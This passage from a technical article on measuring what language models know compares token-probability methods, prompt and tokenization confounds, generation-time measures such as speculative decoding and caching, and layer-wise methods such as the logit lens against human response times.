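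Dividing a word's total log probability by its number of tokens can be misleading when comparing single words. Suppose one word is a single token with a log probability of −6 bits, and another has two tokens with −9 and −0.1 bits. The second token is almost certain once the first has appeared, like "ich" after "ostr". The two-token word's total is −9.1 bits, so it is less than an eighth as probable as the first word, but its average of −4.55 bits ranks it higher. For single words it is better to choose targets with the same number of tokens. Tokenizers differ, so researchers must check the token counts for each model family.

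Many tokenizers treat "bird" with a space before it as a different token from "bird" without one. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, therefore gave all the answer options the same format, with a leading space where it would naturally occur, and repeated the tests with other formats. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of four forms of each word: lower-case and capitalised, each with and without a leading space. It counts only the first token of each form, which can cause a different error if a word has several tokens.

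*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) gives an example of this error. The model had to continue with "heads" or "tails", and some models wrote the words in capitals, which their tokenizers split into several tokens. The token "HEAD" can begin "HEADLINES" as well as "HEADS". The paper therefore multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in each spelling, then adds up the results for the different spellings. It also reports how much of the total probability the two answers received, with a median of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.56. A low total means that the model would probably have produced some other text.

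### Prompt wording

Even a perfect score for the target depends on the exact wording of the request. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the probability that two large models would begin their answer with "apple", adding up the forms with and without a capital letter and a leading space.

| Prompt | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
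| Name a fruit. | over 99.8% | 1.6% |
| A fruit: | not reported | 88.5% |
| Name a word. | 96.9% | 0.01% |
| Say a word, any word. | 68.0% | below 0.01% |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | below 0.01% |
| Say a word. | 21.3% | 0.01% |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | below 0.01% |
| Name the first word that comes to mind. | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Qwen's probability for "apple" ranges from over 99 per cent to about 2 per cent, depending on the prompt. Some of this variation is reasonable, because a fruit is a narrower request than a word, and "random" invites a less obvious choice. Neither reason explains why the probabilities after "Name a word" and "Say a word" differ by a factor of more than four. Llama's probability for "apple" falls from 88.5 per cent after "A fruit:" to 1.6 per cent after "Name a fruit", where its most probable token is "P" at 86 per cent. Several fruits begin with that letter,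 so we can't tell from the table which one Llama would have named. A researcher who tried only one prompt could conclude that apples are central to Llama's category of fruit or that they hardly belong to it.

Wording has less effect further into an answer. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then measured the probabilities of the same tokens after other prompts. Rewording the request changed a token's probability by 0.010 on average, and asking the model to rate the poem instead of writing it changed the probability by 0.034. In a larger set of prompts, the difference between two wordings of the same request reached 0.024. They describe how the effect of the rating prompt declines with the token's position $x$ by

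$$y = 0.0427\,e^{-0.0083x} + 0.0016$$

which gives about 0.041 at the tenth token and 0.020 at the hundredth. Most experiments on knowledge measure the first word after the prompt, where wording probably matters most. An average of absolute differences also hides large changes in improbable words. A word whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has become ten times as probable, but it adds only 0.009 to the difference.

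The main control is to use several wordings and report how much the result varies between them, because a pattern that holds across wordings is better evidence about a model's knowledge than any single probability. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asks factual questions using different names for the same person or thing, such as abbreviations, pseudonyms and married names. Rewording the questions changed accuracy, but the differences between types of name stayed largely the same.

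### Option order

If the prompt lists the possible answers as A and B, a model may favour one letter or position regardless of the answers' content. Janeiro and colleagues cite studies in which models preferred certain letters, and one in which changes such as reordering and rewording the options made model rankings unstable.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, presented every pair of sentences in both orders. Let $C_A$ be the prompt with the better sentence as A, and $C_B$ the prompt with the better sentence as B. The model's answer counts as correct if

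$$P(\text{A} \mid C_A) \times P(\text{B} \mid C_B) > P(\text{B} \mid C_A) \times P(\text{A} \mid C_B)$$

A constant preference for one letter cancels when we compare the product of the correct letters' probabilities with the product of the incorrect letters' probabilities, because it multiplies both products by the same amount. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.9 when A is correct and 0.7 when B is correct, with the rest going to B. A is more probable both times, but the product for the correct letters, $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, is larger than the product for the incorrect letters, $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, so the answer counts as correct.

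*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) adds a stricter check, order consistency, which is the share of pairs for which the model chooses the same sentence in both orders. The model in the example is inconsistent on this pair. The paper compares scoring methods only for models whose consistency is above 0.6. Consistency matters for anyone who needs reliable answers, but the combined score from both orders is more sensitive to weak knowledge that a strong preference for one letter can hide.

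### Post-training

After a model has learned to predict text, it usually goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and answer in a certain style. This can change the probability of an answer without changing what the model knows. In the test with "heads" and "tails", the Gemma 3 Instruct models often put their answers in bold or in capitals. The researchers had to count twelve spellings of each answer for these models, but only two or three for the Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. In those three families, the omitted spellings never received more than 8 per cent of the probability. Counting only the usual spellings for Gemma would have made its models appear much less likely to give either answer.

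Post-training can also interfere with the frequency correction. Janeiro and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sarah Wiegreffe and others in which reweighting by PMI could worsen the results of instruction-tuned models. The most direct control is to test the same items on a model before and after post-training, if the developer has published both versions. Marklová and colleagues did not have such pairs but found the difference between writing and rating prompts in two base models and three instruction-tuned ones, so post-training is not necessary for that effect.

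### Direct probabilities and prompted judgements

A researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is acceptable, or which of two sentences is better, instead of measuring the sentences' probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods. The model's judgements were generally worse than the probability measurements, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong judgement does not establish that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, since the model also has to understand and answer the question.

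Later results limit this conclusion to weaker models. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024, according to Pasternak, that the gap shrinks as models get larger. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Hu and Kyle Mahowald found that the judgements of sufficiently large models were slightly more accurate than their probabilities.

Pasternak's own experiment found some much larger differences. It tested whether models know which word to emphasise in a sentence. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The experiment used 282 such pairs, with emphasis in capitals, bold, italics and other formats, and 17 instruction-tuned models with 600 million to 35 billion parameters. Sentence probabilities favoured the better sentence more often than chance in every model, and they were more accurate than the models'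 judgements in the smaller ones. But the three highest scores all came from asking models to choose between the two sentences. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 95.3 per cent.

Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise words without being asked to, so both sentences are improbable and the small difference between their probabilities is hard to measure. When the model instead chooses between two sentences in its prompt, it doesn't matter how likely it would be to write them. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of punctuation, which models are even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell for both methods, but usually by less for choices. Choices were significantly more accurate than probabilities in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, compared with 5 in the first experiment.

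In a control without the question or background, the larger models scored slightly above chance, so a few of the pairs contained clues to the answer. Accuracy was much higher with the context, which means the models used it.

Judgements and probabilities may also depend on different knowledge. Song and colleagues found no evidence that models consult their own probabilities when they judge sentences. Pasternak compares the two methods to comprehension and production in people, and argues that both are legitimate measures. If that is right, the two can disagree without either being wrong, so a claim about a model's knowledge should specify which method supports it. The same caution applies to studies that ask a model whether a fact is true and score the probability of "True".

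*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) compares token probabilities with the probabilities a model states when asked. ChatGPT 4o-mini rated 96,800 journal articles on a four-point scale. Asking it for the percentage chance of each score made its ratings agree much less well with expert assessments of the authors' departments, whereas calculating an average from the token probabilities of the four scores improved agreement slightly. The departmental assessments are only a rough measure of an individual article's quality, but the comparison suggests that stated percentages are a poor substitute for token probabilities.

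### What limited access allows

Some commercial systems return only short lists of log probabilities, which are often not enough for these methods. In April 2025, for example, Thelwall and Yang could obtain at most the five most probable tokens from ChatGPT. If the target is missing from such a list, its probability can't exceed either the lowest one on the list or the total left over. If the five probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, the remaining tokens share 0.04, and none of them can be above 0.02. A missing target therefore has a surprisal of at least 5.6 bits, but the list doesn't show how much higher it is.

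This is a serious problem for the frequency correction because the target is usually improbable in the neutral context. In the barn example, "goat" would be missing from the list after "There stood a", so its probability there could be anything up to 0.02. Even if the list after "In the barn stood a" included "goat" at 0.004, we would know only that the ratio of the two probabilities is at least 0.2, so we couldn't tell whether the barn makes "goat" more or less probable. Open-weight models avoid the problem because researchers can read the whole distribution.

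Models that write reasoning tokens before the answer add another complication. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is an average over every possible reasoning text $r$:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, a single run gives only $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $r$ that the model happened to write. If that reasoning concludes that a canary is a bird, "bird" will have a probability close to 1, whatever the model would have predicted without reasoning. Lederman and Mahowald therefore turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. If a model always reasons, researchers have to run it many times and average the results, even if the provider returns probabilities for the final answer.

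### A design that controls for these confounds

The following experiment could test whether an open-weight model links members more closely to their immediate category than to a broader one, as Collins and Quillian's hierarchy predicts.

1. Choose 40 members, such as "canary", "carrot" and "hammer", and give each a near category and a far one. For "canary" these are "bird" and "animal". Match the near and far categories on frequency as closely as possible, and use only words that are one token in the model.
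2. Write six prompts with the same meaning, such as "Canaries are a kind of". This wording avoids the article, since "A canary is a" would favour "bird" and "A canary is an" would favour "animal".
3. Write a neutral version of each prompt, such as "These are a kind of".
4. Add up the probabilities of each category word's usual spellings, and check that the model doesn't mostly continue with something else.
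5. Subtract the log probability in the neutral version from the log probability in the full prompt.

This gives a score $y_{ijk}$ for member $i$, category $j$ and prompt $k$, and 480 scores in all. The researcher then fits the regression

$$y_{ijk} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_{ij} + \beta_2 c_{ij} + u_i + a_i n_{ij} + w_k + b_k n_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is 1 for the near category and 0 for the far one, and $c_{ij}$ is the logarithm of how often the member and the category occur together in a large collection of text. The result of interest is $\beta_1$, the advantage of the near category after allowing for $c_{ij}$. The random effects $u_i$ and $w_k$ let average scores differ between members and between prompts. The terms $a_i$ and $b_k$ let the advantage itself differ, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ covers everything else. Pasternak used a simpler regression of this kind, with random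 effects for the item and the style of emphasis.

The random effects for prompts matter because the researcher wants a conclusion about the model that holds beyond the six prompts tested. Suppose that the advantage of the near category is 1.2, 0.9, −0.3, 1.5, 0.4 and 1.1 bits in the six prompts. The mean is 0.8 bits, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.5. Someone who had tried only the third prompt would have reached the opposite conclusion. Adding more prompts would narrow the interval, but running the same ones again would not, since the model would return almost exactly the same probabilities.

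The regression can separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of co-occurrence only if the two predict different results for some items. Texts probably mention canaries with "bird" more often than with "animal", so both predict a higher score for "bird". "Dog" is more useful because it is closer to "mammal" than to "animal" in the hierarchy, but people probably write about dogs as animals more often than as mammals. The hierarchy therefore predicts a higher score for "mammal", while co-occurrence predicts a higher score for "animal".

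## What generation time measures

People confirmed that a dog is an animal faster than they confirmed that it is a mammal. Anyone can put the same two questions to a chat system and compare the delays, but those delays also depend on network traffic, server load and engineering choices that are unrelated to the content of the questions.

### The parts of a response

A request first travels to the provider's servers and waits until a processor is free. The model then processes the whole prompt in one pass, which also produces the first token of the answer, and generates the remaining tokens afterwards. Some systems also search the web, run other programs or check the text with a safety filter. The total time is

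$$T = T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{prompt}} + (N-1)\,t + T_{\text{other}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model generates, $t$ is the average time for each token after the first, and $T_{\text{other}}$ covers tools and filters.

Engineers usually report two measurements. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token of the answer. Time between tokens is the interval from one token to the next. Any hidden reasoning tokens the model writes come before the first token that the user sees. *AURAL* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech model, took 0.05 seconds to produce its first answer token when it answered directly and 1.22 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning first.

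Suppose the network takes 60 ms, queueing takes 100 ms and processing the prompt takes 40 ms, so the first token arrives after 200 ms. If each later token takes 20 ms, an answer of 11 tokens takes 400 ms and one of 15 tokens takes 480 ms. The four extra tokens add 80 ms, slightly more than the 75 ms that each level of the hierarchy added in Collins and Quillian's experiment.

| Part | What makes it vary | Can the content of the request affect it? |
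|---|---|---|
| Network delay | Distance and internet traffic | Hardly |
| Queueing | Other people's requests | Hardly |
| Prompt processing | Number of tokens, and whether the system has processed the same text recently | Only through the exact wording |
| Number of tokens | Length of the answer and of any reasoning | Yes |
| Time per token | Hardware, other requests and length of the context | Not in an ordinary transformer, but in some other designs |
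| Tools and filters | Whether the system runs a search or a check | Yes |

### Slow and wrong answers in an exam

Total time is hard to interpret. For example, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams in Electrical and Computer Engineering*, gave four models 433 multiple-choice questions in Persian and English through the website Perplexity, with its reasoning option turned on. All four models took longer on the questions they got wrong.

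| Model | Correct answers, median (s) | Wrong answers, median (s) | Text-only questions, median (s) | Questions with a figure, median (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.7 | 89.1 | 41.2 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2 | 59.7 | 25.9 | 72.9 |
| Grok 4 | 24.3 | 94.3 | 17.4 | 133.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2 | 67.8 | 41.0 | 66.5 |

Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad suggest that the times partly reflect how difficult the questions were. But the times also include queueing, network delay and any web searches, and they are confounded by whether a question had a figure. Grok 4 answered 82 per cent of the text-only questions correctly but only 56 per cent of those with a figure. Questions with a figure account for 62 per cent of its wrong answers and only 31 per cent of its correct ones. These questions also took much longer, so its wrong answers could be slower overall even if right and wrong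 answers to the same kind of question took equally long. Comparing right and wrong answers to text-only questions would remove this confound.

The length of the visible answers can hardly explain the difference, because the prompt asked for only the number of the chosen option. Hidden reasoning, image processing and searches could each have caused it, but the total time does not show how much each contributed.

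Delays through a commercial service can also vary greatly from one request to the next. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) tests models in video games that keep running while the model responds. StartLux 27B, running on a single local processor, had a median response time of 0.86 seconds in the game Snake. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, accessed over the internet, generally responded quickly too, but in Mario 5 per cent of its responses took 13.64 seconds or more. A few such delays can raise a model's mean time well above its median. In the exam study, Grok 4 had the lowest median time, at 32 seconds, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest mean because some of Grok's answers took several minutes.

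### How speculative decoding works

An ordinary transformer does the same arithmetic for each token, but many systems no longer generate tokens strictly one at a time. In speculative decoding, a small drafter model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists recent models that come with a drafter, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

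The technique saves time because a processor often spends longer fetching a large model's parameters from memory than calculating with them. Checking five positions in one pass can therefore take about as long as generating one token. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes the procedure, shown here for a draft of four tokens.

1. The draft model generates four tokens, one after another.
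2. The large model processes all four in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities at each position.
3. The system goes through the draft in order. If the large model gives a token at least as high a probability as the draft model did, the system keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability $p/q$, where $p$ is the large model's probability and $q$ the draft model's. It stops at the first rejection.
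4. The system adds one token from the large model, either a replacement for the rejected token or a fifth token if it kept all four.

Leviathan and colleagues prove that every answer has the same probability as it would if the large model generated it alone. In one of their examples, generating 38 tokens took 9 passes through the large model.

Suppose that each draft token has the same chance $a$ of acceptance, independently of the others. Each pass of the large model yields one token for certain. The first draft token adds another with probability $a$, the second adds one only if the system accepts both, with probability $a^2$, and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is

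$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4 = \frac{1-a^5}{1-a}$$

The times below assume that a pass of the large model takes 20 ms and each draft token takes 1 ms, so a round with four draft tokens takes 24 ms. Without a draft model, 50 tokens would take 1,000 ms.

| Acceptance rate | Expected tokens per pass | Time for 50 tokens (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 960 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 619 |
| 0.7 | 2.77 | 433 |
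| 0.9 | 4.10 | 293 |

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) reports typical acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. Even within that range, the generation times of two 50-token answers could differ by 140 ms, although the large model does the same work in each pass.

### Why speed does not measure closeness

The acceptance rate at a given point in the text is the overlap between the two models' probabilities:

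$$a = \sum_y \min\big(p(y),\, q(y)\big)$$

Suppose a model is partway through an answer and has just written "A robin is a" or "A penguin is a". The large model's probabilities below come from the first section. The invented draft model has not learned to distinguish the two birds, so its probabilities are the same after both phrases.

| Next token | Draft model, after either | Large model after "robin" | Large model after "penguin" |
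|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| fish | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| tool | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Acceptance rate (from unrounded values) | | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The system accepts more draft tokens after "penguin" than after "robin", so text about penguins would tend to appear faster, even though the large model gives "bird" a higher probability after "robin". Someone who took speed as a measure of closeness would conclude that penguins are closer to the category of birds than robins are. A faster answer shows that the draft model predicted the text well, but it doesn't show that the large model stores the concepts close together.

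The draft model can be very simple. Leviathan and colleagues also used a bigram model, a table of how often one token follows another, to draft German translations for a model with 11 billion parameters. The large model accepted about 20 per cent of the drafted tokens. By their formula, this acceptance rate makes generation 1.25 times as fast when each draft is three tokens long. Part of a timing effect could therefore come from the frequency of token pairs, just as word counts reproduced part of the typicality effect.

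Speculative decoding has little opportunity to affect the generation time of a short answer such as "bird", because the model produces the first token during its pass over the prompt.

### What makes text easy to draft

Zhou and colleagues trained several drafters on the same data for one large model, Qwen3-8B. They divided ten benchmarks into halves by entropy, the large model's average uncertainty about the next token. Generation was faster on the low-entropy half with every drafter, but how much faster varied.

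| Drafter | Low entropy (tokens per second) | High entropy (tokens per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle-3, with branching drafts | 434 | 304 | 1.43 |
| DFlash | 562 | 332 | 1.69 |
| DSpark | 594 | 342 | 1.74 |

The large model was the same in every row, yet the advantage of predictable text ranged from 43 to 74 per cent. Researchers therefore can't draw a definite conclusion about the large model from the size of a timing effect unless they know which drafter the system uses. These drafters also read the large model's hidden states, so their success partly depends on how much information those states contain about the next few tokens. As with a powerful probe, a drafter's success is only weak evidence that the information is present in those states.

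Text with high entropy can still be generated quickly. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to draft for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Chat had the highest entropy of four kinds of text, but also the highest acceptance rate, at 0.565 compared with 0.518 for mathematics. Abdellatif suggests that both models favour the same stock phrases in conversation, whereas the small model often gets the numbers in mathematics wrong. Within each kind of text, entropy correlated only weakly with acceptance, at −0.15 to −0.20. The experiment covered only one pair of older models and 200 prompts, but it shows that a small model can agree with a large one even when many continuations are plausible.

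Generation time may also depend on the language of the text. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) compares acceptance rates across languages with different amounts of training data. One explanation it offers is that more data for a language makes the large and small models produce more similar text. A larger draft model raised the acceptance rate in every language, so part of the difference between languages is due to the draft model.

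A token's position in the answer is another confound. In Abdellatif's data, the acceptance rate for the first token of each draft rose from 0.520 in the first 32 tokens of the answer to 0.548 in the next 32. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) also reports a rise, in chains of reasoning up to 16,000 tokens long. If the important word comes after a long introduction in one answer and at the start of another, the generation speeds at that word are not comparable.

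Finally, drafting helps less when the system is busy. A drafter that Zhou and colleagues designed made Qwen3-8B 2.67 times as fast with one request at a time, but only 1.49 times as fast with 64 at a time. When the large model had to check up to 16 draft tokens per pass instead of 8, speculative decoding with 64 requests gave almost no benefit and in some cases slightly slowed generation.

### What timing reveals about conversations

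Because of techniques like speculative decoding, someone who can observe encrypted internet traffic, but not read it, can learn limited information about the content of a private conversation from the delays. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) showed that on open-source systems they could identify a conversation's topic, such as medical advice or programming help, with over 90 per cent precision. On commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language.

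Carlini and Nasr informed OpenAI in January 2024 and Anthropic in April 2024. The services fixed a separate leak from message lengths, but the researchers report that their timing method still worked afterwards. Their paper also proposes defences against it.

These results are good evidence that generation time can depend on content in real systems. They do not show that the large models store medicine and programming in different places, because a draft model that predicts one topic better than the other would be enough to produce the timing difference. Carlini and Nasr also list techniques that speed up all inputs equally and so don't cause this leak, such as quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer digits. A researcher who needs a faster model for a timing experiment can use one of these techniques without making the time depend on content.

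### Prompt caching

An earlier request can speed up a later one without changing the model's parameters. For each token in a prompt, the model's attention blocks compute vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use. The system keeps these vectors in memory while it writes the answer. With prompt caching, it also keeps them afterwards, so a new request that begins with exactly the same tokens can reuse them.

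Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and each takes 0.1 ms to process. The first request then needs 200 ms for the prompt. If a second request shares the first 1,900 tokens, the system has to process only the last 100, which takes 10 ms. This shortens the time to first token by 190 ms but leaves the time between later tokens almost unchanged.

Prompt caching can look like priming. A researcher might ask about canaries, then about robins, and find that the second answer starts sooner. If both prompts begin with the same long instructions, the speedup comes from recent use of that exact text, not from a relation between the concepts. An answer about hammers would start sooner too, and changing the first word of the instructions would remove the speedup even if the next question were about canaries again.

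A cache may also expire, or the provider may send the next request to a different machine that lacks the stored vectors. The same pair of questions could then show an apparent priming effect on one day and none on another.

### Expert routing and batches

A mixture-of-experts model does the same amount of arithmetic for each token, but the time per token can still vary because large systems place the model's experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) on different processors and process many users' tokens together.

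Suppose eight processors hold one expert each, and 64 tokens arrive at a layer, each needing two experts. The processors then have 128 calculations to do, or 16 each if the tokens are spread evenly. If 40 of the tokens need the same expert, one processor has 40 calculations to do, and the next layer has to wait for it. If processing time is proportional to the number of calculations, the layer takes 2.5 times as long as it would with an even spread.

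In a mixture-of-experts model, a question about canaries could be slow because other users' questions needed the same experts. The delay reflects hardware load rather than the question's difficulty. Most of this variation disappears when the system generates one token for a single request, because every token uses the same number of experts whatever it means. Which experts a token uses may still depend on its content, but the total time does not identify them.

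Systems also process requests in groups, or batches, when the model has no separate experts. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) ran most of their models on their own workstations and report in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* that batching made processing two to five times as fast. A change in batch size between conditions could easily hide any effect of the questions.

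### Models with adaptive depth

Generation time is most likely to reflect the amount of computation in models that can stop early. Early-exit models skip their remaining layers once an intermediate result meets a criterion, such as a confidence threshold. Recurrent-depth models repeat the same block of layers and can vary the number of repetitions for each token.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) tests a recurrent-depth model that stops when another step hardly changes its prediction, defined as a KL divergence below 0.0005 between the token probabilities after two successive steps. The researchers asked 50 questions from each of several subjects. On average, the model took 3.5 more steps per token on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics.

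The moral questions were not necessarily harder. The criterion measures whether the prediction is still changing, not whether it is correct, and a model can settle quickly on a wrong answer. Mathematical text may also contain more tokens predictable from the previous line. Context clearly mattered, though, because the predictions for three identical full stops in a row settled in different ways.

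The paper also describes a version in which each token starts from the final internal state of the previous token instead of a random one. This saved one or two steps per token on average. Earlier text can therefore speed up later tokens by giving the model a better starting point. A researcher could mistake this speedup for evidence of an association between the words.

Word frequency may also affect the number of steps. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) groups tokens by frequency and reports that repeated steps reduced surprisal by 3.39 nats (about 4.9 bits) for rare tokens, but by 1.92 nats (2.8 bits) for punctuation and single bytes. If a model continued for as long as further steps helped, rare words would probably take longer. *LT2* (2026) points out that with adaptive stopping, the same token can stop at different depths in different inputs. An experiment can therefore hold frequency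 constant by comparing the same word in two contexts.

A model can also settle on a token before it finishes computing. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) examines a model with 24 repeated steps by reading its most probable token after each one. The model had settled on about half of the tokens by step 16 and 80.9 per cent by step 23, but it still completed all 24 steps for every token.

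### Depth and known difficulty

Natural language provides no independent measure of how much computation a token needs. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) therefore used arithmetic, other algorithmic tasks and an artificial language, whose difficulty they could calculate. They tested two versions of a recurrent model. One sets the number of steps for each token in advance, and the other checks after every step whether to continue.

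Training discouraged unnecessary steps through the loss function

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad p(d) \propto b^{-d}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ measures prediction error, $q$ is the model's distribution over the number of steps $d$, and $p$ is a fixed distribution that favours few steps when $b$ is above 1. The second term includes a cost of $\gamma \log b$ for each additional expected step. The number of steps therefore depends on a price that the developers set as well as on the task.

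Both versions took more steps on harder tokens, although their training included no information about which tokens were hard. In the artificial language, the number of steps correlated with the number of multiplications, one measure of difficulty, at 0.65 for the version that chose in advance and 0.49 for the other. This is better evidence than the differences between school subjects, because Moosa and colleagues knew the difficulty independently of the model.

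Two other results limit what we can infer from the number of steps. The version that chose in advance how many steps to take relied on fixed features of the input's structure, so its times would partly reflect how hard a problem looked at the start. When inputs were larger than any in training, the models took more steps but still failed, so more computation is not a sign that a model is carrying out the right procedure.

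Wang and colleagues also found that their speech model took more steps on harder questions. The model reasons in hidden states instead of words, which reduced the time to the first answer token from 1.22 to 0.10 seconds. In training, a fully correct answer earned a reward of 1.5 if the model took one hidden step and 1.0 if it took the maximum of 64. A different reward could have changed the model's generation times without changing its knowledge much.

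An adaptive model might take one more step to confirm that a canary is an animal than to confirm that it is a bird. The extra step could come from a search up a hierarchy, or from a stopping rule that needs more steps for less common combinations of words. Generation time therefore needs the same controls for frequency, wording and co-occurrence as token probabilities.

### A controlled timing experiment

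A researcher with an open-weight adaptive model could run the canary experiment using 40 category members, such as "canary", each paired with a near and a far category.

1. Run the model on a local machine, with no network connection, queue, tools or filters involved.
2. Process one request at a time, a batch size of one, and clear all stored keys and values before each request.
3. Use prompts with the same number of tokens in both conditions, and time the same number of answer tokens at the same positions. Record the time to first token separately from the time between later tokens.
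4. Discard the first runs, because a processor's speed can change as it warms up. Then run all the prompts in a new random order in each of 50 rounds, so that any later drift affects both conditions equally.
5. Repeat everything with the same model fixed at a constant number of steps.

The fifth step provides the control. With a constant number of steps, the near and far categories should take equally long. Any difference that remains must come from the equipment, the prompts or the software, so the researcher subtracts it:

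$$\delta = (T_{\text{far}} - T_{\text{near}})_{\text{adaptive}} - (T_{\text{far}} - T_{\text{near}})_{\text{fixed}}$$

The times below are invented.

| Version of the model | Near category (ms) | Far category (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive number of steps | 52.0 | 55.5 | 3.5 |
| Constant number of steps | 48.0 | 48.5 | 0.5 |

Here $\delta$ is 3.0 ms. Repeating the runs reduces machine noise, but not the variation between members. If $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 4 ms across the 40 members, its standard error is about 0.6 ms and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 ms.

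The same design works for speculative decoding if the researcher turns off the draft model for the control. The researcher can also replace the draft model with a different one. If the difference between near and far categories changes, at least part of it comes from the draft model, since the large model is unchanged.

Anyone who can run these experiments can also count the steps or accepted draft tokens directly, which is more precise than timing them. Timing is most tempting with closed models, because outsiders cannot see those counts. They can match prompt and answer lengths, randomise the order and repeat the test at different times of day, but they cannot choose the batch size, be sure the cache is empty or turn off speculative decoding. If a timing difference remained after the controls available to them, it would show that some part of the system responds to the content of the prompt,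 but not that this part is the model's store of knowledge.

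## Layer depth and reasoning length compared with human response times

Generation time depends on servers, caches and draft models as well as on the question, so researchers have looked for substitutes that they can count and that don't depend on the speed of the machine. One is the layer at which a model's prediction settles on an answer. Another is the number of reasoning tokens a model writes before it answers. Researchers have compared both with the time people take on the same items.

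### The logit lens

The usual way to find out whether an answer already leads in an early layer is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's last step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_\ell(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)_y$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the final position after layer $\ell$, $\text{Norm}$ is the rescaling that the model normally applies after its last layer, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The result is a provisional probability for each token.

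The method often gives sensible predictions because each layer only adds to the existing vector, so early and late hidden states are similar. But training adjusts the unembedding only for the final layer. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) point out that the method isn't guaranteed to produce a meaningful distribution at earlier layers.

The logit lens shows the layer at which an answer becomes readable through the unembedding, which may be later than the layer that computed it. For example, if layer 10 identifies the right answer but encodes it in a rotated form, and layer 20 reverses the rotation, the logit lens would show nonsense from layer 10 to layer 19. A researcher might then conclude that the model found the answer at layer 20.

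The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces this problem by first passing the hidden state through a linear map. Each layer has its own map, trained to make the layer's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. But the map may supply part of the prediction itself, as a powerful probe can, so a result that holds with both lenses is more convincing than a result from either alone.

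### Time to decision and change of mind

The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but many people think first of Chicago, which is much larger. Hu and colleagues tested whether language models also favour the tempting answer before the correct one. At each layer they calculated

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{wrong})$$

which is positive when Springfield leads and negative when Chicago does. From these values they derived two measures. The "time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end:

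$$\text{TTD} = \min\{\ell : \Delta_k \ge 0 \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

If the correct answer does not lead at the end, the time to decision is $L$, the number of layers. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which would always select the last layer, but its description requires the first such layer.)

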